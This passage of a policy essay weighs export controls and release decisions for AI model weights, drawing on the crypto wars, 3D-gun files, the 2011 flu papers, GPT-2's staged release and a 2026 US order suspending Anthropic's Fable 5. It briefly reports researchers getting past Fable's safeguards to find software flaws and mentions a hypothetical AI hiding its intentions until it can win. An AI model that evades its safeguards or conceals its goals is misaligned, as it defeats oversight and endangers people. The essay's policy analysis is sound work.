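The comparison with fissile material supports a modest policy on training. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and governments that control chip sales can identify most of them and slow down those they refuse to supply. This also supports a duty to announce large training runs in advance, which Klyman and Piliero would adapt from a US-Soviet agreement about dangerous manoeuvres at sea. It does not justify predicting that latecomers will stay behind for decades, as some did with the bomb.

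Using a finished model takes far fewer chips. Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model of its time, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Stored compactly, at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes, so it would take at least 18 H100s to hold in memory. That is beyond a home computer, but a tiny order for a company that rents out chips, and far too small for export controls to catch. Smaller models need fewer chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

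Chips do limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once, but this restrains an army or a surveillance agency more than a small group with one target. Chips also limit further development. Astral Codex Ten recalls that in 2016 some critics of OpenAI's plan to be open imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak and let anyone who had them run a frontier laboratory. In fact, someone with a downloaded model can use it but can't build a more capable one without a great deal of computing power.

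A finished model on its developer's own servers is an intermediate case, because it can be guarded, as fissile material can, but a thief needs to copy it only once. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability away from small groups therefore has to act before anyone publishes the weights, and it can learn from chip sales which developers to watch. Refusing chips to a developer beyond the reach of US orders, such as Moonshot, may delay its next model without affecting whether the company publishes it.

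## Is it like encryption? Whether controls on code can work

Encryption software, like model weights, costs almost nothing to copy. The United States spent most of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners and then largely gave up. Supporters of open weights conclude from this that controls on code are futile, harm defenders, and violate free speech. Each claim needs its own test, because whether a control works does not determine whether it violates free speech.

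### The crypto wars

At the start of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, mainly so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of the key, a secret number. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 idle computers. A 128-bit key, which American customers could buy, would have taken him 2⁸⁸ times as long.

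In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email strongly. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. The government did not apply the export rules to books. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could freely export a cryptography textbook but needed a licence for a floppy disk with the same code on it. While Zimmermann was under investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the instructions as a programmer writes them, as a printed book. A reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version in 1997.

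In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking police access. The scheme was voluntary, few people wanted a telephone with a spare key when other products came without one, and it failed within a few years.

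The best-known court case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish both the code and the paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It held that cryptographers express ideas in source code as mathematicians do in equations, and objected that the rules gave officials boundless discretion. But the ruling has no legal force. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government settled before they could decide, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

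Other courts adopted the reasoning anyway, with limits. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a second appeals court agreed that source code can be speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third agreed but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

By then the government had mostly retreated. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), a presidential order of November 1996 had moved encryption software from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. In January 2000 Commerce let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and let people publish source code if they notified the government. Foreign competition had helped change officials' minds. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from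 35 other countries.

### Were the controls futile?

The controls did not stop anyone determined to have strong encryption, because PGP was available. They did affect people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Foreign users of American web browsers, for example, had weak keys for years. So the rules missed many of the people intelligence agencies most wanted to overhear and left ordinary users less safe.

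People now say much the same about AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls, though it can regulate AI better at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges the government to abandon export controls that fail and let defensive tools spread. How far the history of encryption supports them depends on why encryption was so hard to contain.

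| | Encryption software in the 1990s | Published weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy it at almost no cost? | Yes | Yes | No, unless someone steals the weights |
| Can they run it on ordinary equipment? | Yes | Only the smaller models | Yes, but only through the provider |
| Can outsiders build their own? | Yes, a good programmer could | Only a few well-funded developers | Only a few well-funded developers |

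The first row matters most after publication. Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes and would take about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, and no government could find every copy. Having to rent chips to run the largest models is only a small obstacle.

The third row matters most before publication. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, so to prevent such programs, a government would have had to watch every capable programmer. Very few companies can train a frontier model, and officials know who they are. The encryption precedent therefore doesn't show that a rule against publishing weights must fail. But an American rule could fail if developers elsewhere publish equally good models, as the 805 foreign encryption products illustrate.

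Encryption also ages more slowly than AI. A message encrypted well in 1995 may still be unreadable, so one leaked program, PGP, was enough to defeat the controls for good. An old model is much worse at hacking than a new one, so withholding the next model can still be worthwhile after the last one has spread. This is less true of a fixed danger, such as help with making a pandemic virus, where one release would be enough to defeat the controls.

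### Did they harm defenders?

The best support for this conclusion comes from the history of encryption, where export controls were still harming people's security 15 years after the government relaxed them. To sell abroad, companies had built weak export modes into their software, and many left them there after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that numerous websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys, so an attacker could force a supposedly secure connection to use one.

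But encryption mostly protects its user. Criminals use it to hide their activities, and extortionists use it to lock their victims' files, but it can't break into a computer by itself, as some AI models can. Anyone who uses encryption to argue that wide access to AI favours defenders assumes that AI also mostly protects its users. At best, that is true where people can patch flaws in time.

The Clipper chip is a closer match for a hosted model than PGP is. Clipper and hosted models both give users a strong tool while letting someone else monitor how they use it. Clipper failed because people had equally good alternatives that nobody could monitor. Hosted models are still better than open-weight ones, so users have a reason to accept monitoring. If open-weight models catch up, the people with the most to hide will probably switch first, including both Gladstein's dissidents and the attackers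 providers hope to catch.

### Files for printing guns

People can copy files for 3D-printed guns as easily as encryption software, but the files are used to make weapons. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted the design of a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then had the group take it down under the arms-export rules that had once covered encryption, but copies stayed up on other sites.

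The group sued, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016 an appeals court gave more weight to national security and declined to suspend the restriction while the case continued, with one judge dissenting. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states went to court to stop it. Commerce took over regulation of the files in 2020. The current rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, still controls software for producing firearms after it has been published. The rule applies to files posted online that are ready for a machine to use.

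Like encryption, this case suggests that controls won't keep files off the internet, since the gun files stayed online despite the order. It differs as a legal precedent, because the government freed encryption code but kept its rule on gun files, although both spread just as easily. Ease of copying therefore can't be the whole reason for freeing encryption. The file's function must matter too, and some model weights may do things closer to making a gun than to keeping a message private.

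### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor who supports open models, reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that something can be both code and speech, not that "code is speech." Courts, he says, still have to ask whether a rule targets what the code expresses or what it does. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, robbing a bank would also be protected, because it shows people how to rob a bank.

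Source code passes Rozenshtein's test because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas. Weights fail, he argues, because they are billions of numbers that even an expert can't understand without running the model or analysing it by computer. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats sharing weights as conduct. Muffett, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answered by predicting that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026, as activists had done in the 1990s with a short encryption program. The source code of PGP, another encryption program, fit in a book, but Kimi K3's weights would fill more than a million 500-page volumes, at one character per parameter and 5,000 characters per page. Length doesn't decide what counts as speech, but people printed PGP partly because other people could read it.

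Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the most serious reply. He says that weights are data, not instructions, and that they represent a vast collection of human speech. Developers decide what goes into that collection, much as an editor does, and US courts protect editorial choices. He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the weights, since nobody can read the raw file of a photograph either. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's, so weights can carry a point of view.

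The comparison with a photograph is the weak part of this argument. Software turns the file back into the picture that the photographer chose, but a model's weights produce whatever a user asks for. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and two co-authors point out that developers design models to say essentially everything, including things that neither developer nor user believes. Paradis has a stronger argument about points of view, and Rozenshtein and his co-authors accept that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. But a government can forbid the release of a model that helps people make weapons, regardless of which news channel the model resembles.

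Whether a restriction survives in court depends largely on how strictly the court examines it. If weights are speech, the government must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If they are mainly functional, an important interest is enough, as long as the rule is unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Paradis notes that national security rules have sometimes passed the stricter test, so even a win for his side would not make every restriction unlawful.

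The case for protecting a model's answers doesn't depend on the weights. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies partly on readers' right to receive information, which doesn't require a human author. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use models, but notes that most use hosted ones and so don't need the weights. His reply works only while the government leaves hosted models alone, which it did not do in June 2026. Soon afterwards thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants courts to protect the creation and use of frontier AI and told his own side to move beyond "code is speech".

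### What counts as published

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology and software from US export controls once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for instance in a library or on an open website. Researchers can therefore post unclassified papers without a licence. Exceptions include gun files and encryption software, although the Bureau of Industry and Security lifts the controls on publicly available encryption source code if the publisher meets any notification requirement that applies.

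This published-information exclusion shaped the first US attempt to control weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Issued in the last days of the Biden administration, the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bureau reasoned that a terrorist group with a stolen copy could keep the model's abilities permanently. Companies based in 18 allied countries were exempt if they met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse applications for other destinations.

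The rule exempted published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that for now the benefits of openness outweighed the risks, citing small groups that study safety and defences and small companies that build translation tools. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal them. It put no new limits on using a model over the internet.

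Each exemption makes sense on its own, but together they had a strange effect. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for the whole world. Each stronger open model would also have exempted every weaker closed model, so a developer in any country could have narrowed American controls by publishing a more powerful model. The bureau kept the right to reconsider if open models became more dangerous.

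The rule never had any practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 2026 decision by Congress's auditor, found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it formally, although several legal commentators have written that it was rescinded. Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026, but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew it in March. The law firm Pillsbury advises exporters to keep checking their transactions against the old rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

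### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a letter arrived on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular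 frontier model.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the weakness could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in the company's tests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order took little from attackers, because they could still use the other models.

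The legal basis was also in doubt. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might call an export: the weights, a dangerous answer, and any access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. An answer might count if it contained the information needed to build something already subject to export controls. Access is the hardest to justify calling an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

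Commerce could reply that access gives away the technology bit by bit because of distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. People can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules don't treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay suggests that Anthropic might also have invoked the exclusion for published information. That seems unlikely to have succeeded, since many people had used Fable but the public had never received a copy.

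On 23 June Legion, a start-up that makes software for lawyers, sued to overturn the order, partly because it had employees in Canada who used Fable. Three days later Commerce let some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. On 30 June it withdrew the order. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its letter, which said a licence was "no longer required". By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says stops the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Users got Fable back on 1 July.

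The episode is poor evidence that controls on AI are futile. No order could have removed PGP from the world's computers, but one letter made two models unavailable everywhere in an evening. The episode fits better with the conclusion that controls can hurt defenders. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, judged that an order meant to stop attackers had ended up hurting defenders. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and said the testers had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". Competitors carried on during the ban, and as it ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back*.

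The digital rights group EFF, which had represented Bernstein, applied "code is speech" to the order. The argument applies only loosely, because Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, while Fable's users wanted to use a service. EFF's complaint about fairness is closer to *Bernstein*. EFF objects that the government restricted one company it was already in a legal fight with and left similar models alone, without stating any clear standard. The judges in *Bernstein* had objected to the same kind of government discretion.

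### China's draft and the choice of what to control

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

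| | Sending closed weights abroad | Foreigners using a hosted model | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | Licence for the largest models | Free | Free |
| US order of June 2026 (withdrawn) | Licence for two models | Licence for the same two | Not covered |
| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Controlled if listed | Free | Free |

The January rule and the Chinese draft follow the lesson of PGP by not restricting public code. They also leave hosted use unrestricted, although the June order proved easiest to enforce there. There are sensible reasons for this. A provider can watch its users and withdraw access, so a government has less need to keep foreigners out, and a ban on foreign users takes customers away from its own companies.

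Encryption is a poor guide to whether controls on hosted models will work, but a better guide to the harm a badly designed control will do. A government that restricts a hosted model should publish its standard, apply it to every model of similar ability, and arrange access for defenders before the order takes effect. Otherwise attackers will switch to the next-best model while law-abiding security teams lose their tools, as foreign users of American browsers once lost strong encryption keys.

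The encryption precedent is strong for open-weight models that have already been published, and a ban on copying them would mostly bind people who were never going to attack anyone. It is weak before publication, because a handful of developers decide whether to publish, and their governments can order them not to. Beijing, though not Washington, can give Moonshot that order. The Chinese draft exempts only what is already public and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need permission before publishing a new model that uses a listed technology. If the final version works that way, China will be able to restrict open weights, which the American rule of 2025 deliberately left uncontrolled.

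## How much should it matter that a release cannot be undone?

A government that leaves open weights uncontrolled can change its rule later, but it can't recall the models that people downloaded in the meantime. Reversibility concerns whether anyone can undo the effects of a release or a restriction, and how difficult that would be. It can distinguish otherwise similar cases. A model would have the same abilities on the first day whether its developer offered it through its own servers or published the weights, but if the release turned out to be a mistake, the developer could withdraw only the hosted version.

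A provider can switch off a hosted model. Anthropic did so for every user after the US order of June 2026, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Nobody can do that with published weights. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent, where users copy files from one another and no single party controls them. Scientific findings are just as hard to take back once people have read them.

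Even with a hosted model, the provider can only withdraw access. Users keep the answers they already have, a rival may have trained its own model on those answers, and a virus made with the model's help would keep spreading after the provider closed the account.

### What it is worth to find out first

Economists worked out how to value reversibility in the 1970s while studying wild land. A government can build on a valley now or leave it alone and decide later, but once it has built, it can't restore the valley. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that if the government may learn more about the valley's worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, because the government can still act on what it learns. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value, since "option value" has other meanings in economics.

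Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrated this with a wild relative of corn, found in the mountains of western Mexico, that might lead to a cheaper crop. Using partly invented figures, they expected future benefits of $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. The option value still came to $328 million, so the government should develop the land only if development was worth at least that much more than preservation in the first period alone.

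The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose a model would be useful for two periods, with a benefit of 10 in each. With probability p, it would also cause harm of 200 in every period when people could use it. The developer learns whether it would cause the harm at the end of the first period, even if it has not released the model. The developer has three choices.

- Release the model irrevocably. The benefits are 20 and the expected harm is 400p, so the release is worth 20 − 400p.
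- Wait for one period and test. The first period yields nothing. In the second, the developer releases the model only if it is safe, which has probability 1 − p, so waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p), or 10 − 10p.
- Release the model revocably. The first period is worth 10 − 200p. The developer then withdraws the model if it is harmful, so the second period is worth 10 − 10p, and the total is 20 − 210p.

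An irrevocable release beats waiting if 20 − 400p is more than 10 − 10p, so p must be below 10/390, or about 2.6%. If the release can be revoked, 20 − 210p must be more than 10 − 10p, so p only has to be below 10/200, or 5%.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Irrevocable release | Wait and test | Revocable release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 9.9 | 17.9 |
| 2% | 12 | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| 4% | 4 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
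| 6% | −4 | 9.4 | 7.4 |

At 4%, the developer should release a hosted model at once but test before publishing weights, even though the model and the danger are the same. If the developer could learn nothing by waiting, it would have to release the model untested in the second period, which would be worth 10 − 8 = 2, so an immediate irrevocable release, worth 4, would be better. Testing raises the value of waiting from 2 to 9.6, and the difference of 7.6 is the option value.

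These thresholds depend on several assumptions. The example treats future benefits as equal to present ones, uses only expected values, and assumes that nobody else will release a similar model. It also assumes that withdrawing a model ends the harm at once, which understates the danger of a revocable release if the harm is an epidemic. Finally, it assumes that the test is perfect and that its only drawback is delay. If the test caught a harmful model only half the time, waiting would be worth less, and the threshold for an irrevocable release would rise from 2.6% to 3.4%.

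The number of periods matters more. With ten periods instead of two, the threshold for an irrevocable release drops to about 0.5%, because a mistake does harm in all ten, while the threshold for a revocable release stays at 5%. So irreversibility should matter more for lasting dangers, such as help with making a pandemic virus, than for an old model's hacking skills.

### What if only a release can teach?

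Fisher and Hanemann assumed that learning doesn't depend on developing the land. This suits their example, since botanists study a wild plant by preserving it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) similarly assumed that society learns about AI's risks as time passes, and concluded that people should adopt AI gradually.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considered the case where harms show up only when people use the technology, so the developer learns nothing by waiting. In the example above, the alternatives to a revocable release would then be to release later, knowing no more than now, or never to release. A revocable release would be better than both as long as 20 − 210p is above zero, so the developer should accept a risk of up to 9.5%, almost twice the earlier figure.

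Gans also considers releasing a technology on a smaller scale. At a risk of 4%, a full irrevocable release is worth 4, while an irrevocable release at 63% of full scale, expanded later if no harm appears, is worth about 5. The smaller release is less likely to reveal the danger, but it leaves less of the technology in the world if the danger is real.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator can't tell how much a company knows and suspects that it cares too little about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may scale up the technology by each date and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The company may go more slowly, and may want to if it sees a danger that the regulator has missed. The proof assumes that nobody can scale the technology back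 down, which fits published weights much better than hosted models.

Laboratory trials can measure an AI model's uplift without any release, but they can't show what criminals will think of. A release can show some of that, and a hosted release shows more than an open one because the provider can see the requests. The argument for learning by release therefore supports offering a model as a hosted service first. But people who can't use a hosted model, such as Gladstein's dissidents, would have to wait for an open release.

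### The flu papers of 2011

In late 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't pass from person to person. The teams had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people.

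Their papers went to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board could only give advice. That December it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it judged that the benefits, such as better vaccines and monitoring of wild birds, didn't justify the risk that somebody would make a weapon. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair said people with a legitimate need to know should still get the details.

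In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised papers, which included more information on how easily the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for one paper and 12 to 6 for the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

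The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. But one of its members, Ken Berns, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for sending the redacted details to the people who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one.

The board's first recommendation kept full publication possible, since a journal can print missing details later but can't make readers forget them. The second vote came about three months after the first, a short delay given what the board learned. But the board also learned that its compromise wouldn't work, which left a choice between publishing everything and telling almost nobody. This weakens the case for holding information back until later. Selective access is easier with AI, because the provider of a hosted model can already serve some people and not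 others.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI took a middle course between publishing GPT-2 in full and withholding it. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. None of these releases could be undone, but the months between them gave OpenAI and its partners time to study the effects of one version before the next came out.

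OpenAI learned a fair amount by releasing GPT-2 in stages. Its partners at Cornell surveyed readers, and in one group 72% found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Another partner showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. In November it reported that readers had rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72), which made the last step look safer. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it couldn't know of every threat.

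CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision as a bid for publicity and a threat to scientific openness, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, rebuilt the model and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but decided against it after talking with the company and others. His choice shows that rivals sometimes hold back when asked, though the two students at Brown still published their version.

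In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as outsized caution. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, objected that the gradual release had been sensible. He worried that the post set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

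Brundage is right that the outcome doesn't show the caution was a mistake. In the example above, a developer with a 4% risk should wait, although the model will turn out to be harmless 96 times in 100. In those 96 cases, critics can say the delay was for nothing. To show that OpenAI was too careful, critics would have to argue that the risk looked negligible in February 2019, as some did, or that no one could learn anything useful by waiting.

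Another weakness of releasing smaller versions of a model first is that they may not show what a larger one can do. If a dangerous ability appears as suddenly as subtraction did in Barak's comparison of two versions of GPT-3, there will be no sign of it in the small version's record. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, made a related point to Nolan. He thinks OpenAI's later practice of learning from each release works best when releases are frequent and differ only a little.

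Other companies mostly didn't copy OpenAI's method of releasing GPT-2 in stages by model size. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry settled on testing models and adding safeguards before release instead of holding models back. In April 2026, however, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others, for defensive security work. This limited the release by customer rather than by size, and because the model was hosted, Anthropic could still end anyone's access.

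### Should governments wait for a warning?

After receiving 332 comments on open weights, NTIA advised the US government in July 2024 that the evidence didn't show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, decide in advance what signs of danger to look for, and be ready to restrict access if those signs appeared.

Monitoring keeps the government's options open only for future models, because developers continue to publish in the meantime and no release can be undone. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a serious risk might emerge only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it. One partial remedy it suggested is to measure how long abilities take to pass from the best closed models to open ones. If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model months before it appears in one that anyone can download,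 the government has time to respond, provided it tests closed models promptly and can act within those months.

In August 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a bolder argument for waiting. He thinks open weights probably won't last, but that campaigning against them now would be a mistake. He thinks the public resents the burden of preparing for a disaster and then demands drastic action after the first small one, as it did after the attacks of September 2001 and in the Covid-19 pandemic. He concludes that people who worry about AI should save their influence for dangers that would give no early warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win.

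He doesn't think criminal hacking is such a danger, because governments will ban open models once criminals use them to do billions of dollars of damage, long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people other than governments, the median number of deaths is zero, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person. He says AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so anthrax letters that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects governments to panic at that point and ban everything.

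The median is a poor guide to this risk. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed a million people, the median death toll would be zero and the average 10,000. His doubling also fits anthrax better than a contagious virus. Help with anthrax might raise the deaths from one to two, but help with a pandemic virus might take an attacker from an unnoticed failure straight to an outbreak that nobody could contain.

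Alexander himself raises what he considers the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. To illustrate how much the speed of AI progress matters, suppose serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average. If AI takes three years to get from the doubling to the thousandfold increase, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 78%. If it takes one year, the chance is 39%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. Doubling their frequency would raise the one-year figure to 63%, which still leaves a 37% chance of no warning.

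His other reply is that hacking alone will alarm people enough. The wave of AI-assisted attacks that autumn, after he wrote, is an early test of this. The NCSC responded by advising companies on how to protect themselves, which is far short of a ban on open weights. The damage may not yet have been large enough to test his prediction properly, but the NCSC's response does suggest that a first warning can lead to advice instead of restrictions.

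Released weights remain available whatever governments do afterwards. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, says that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. It warns that people may discover a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it.

A ban after the first anthrax deaths would leave the model that helped the killer on thousands of computers. If that model merely doubles an attacker's effectiveness, people can live with it, and the ban will have stopped the far more dangerous models to come. Alexander's argument therefore survives this objection, but only if abilities grow in small steps from one release to the next, the warning comes early, and the ban binds every developer able to take the next step, including those in China. If any of these conditions fails, the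 first widely noticed disaster may come from a model that is already too dangerous to have in circulation.

### Restrictions can also be hard to undo

Delaying a model's release is reversible only if the restriction is actually lifted once the model is shown to be safe. The OECD notes in its account of option value that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, so the argument for keeping options open can also count against a restriction.

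In January 2012, for example, the researchers who wrote the two flu papers and their colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories unrelated to those experiments, the US government stopped funding certain work on flu and two other viruses until it had a new policy. According to Epstein's chronology, the health department issued its new framework more than three years later, in December 2017. Because of the encryption rules, software still contained weak keys 15 years after the government relaxed those rules.

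Restrictions can last because people come to depend on them. An agency that licenses models will have staff and a budget to protect, and the companies that hold licences will have a reason to keep newcomers out. If only a few companies may offer the strongest models, they will grow richer and more influential, which makes the rule harder to repeal. Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers of closed models decide by themselves what everyone else's AI may do. A government that controlled those few companies could use the same power against its critics.

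Lost research may never be recovered. Some work on how models function, and on how to make them safer, requires the weights. Scientists who can't get them for several years will move to other subjects. Companies also regularly retire hosted models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Even the prospect of a rule can discourage people. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended.

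In the two-period example, suppose there is a chance q that the restriction stays in place even after the tests show the model is safe. Waiting is then worth only (1 − q) × (10 − 10p).

| Chance that the restriction outlasts its reason | An irrevocable release beats waiting if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 5% |

A real risk of permanent restriction justifies accepting more danger from a release, though in this example at most about twice as much. Because the example covers only two periods, it understates both the loss from a bad rule, which can block useful models for decades, and the harm from an irrevocable release.

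A restriction is still easier to undo than a release, because a legislature can repeal a law that its supporters want to keep but can't delete every copy of a file. Lawmakers can also reduce q in advance by making a restriction expire after a fixed time unless they vote to renew it, so that its supporters have to make their case again. Published weights can't be made to expire, although an expiry date on a restriction wouldn't bring back research that had already stopped.

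## What should decide when the criteria disagree?

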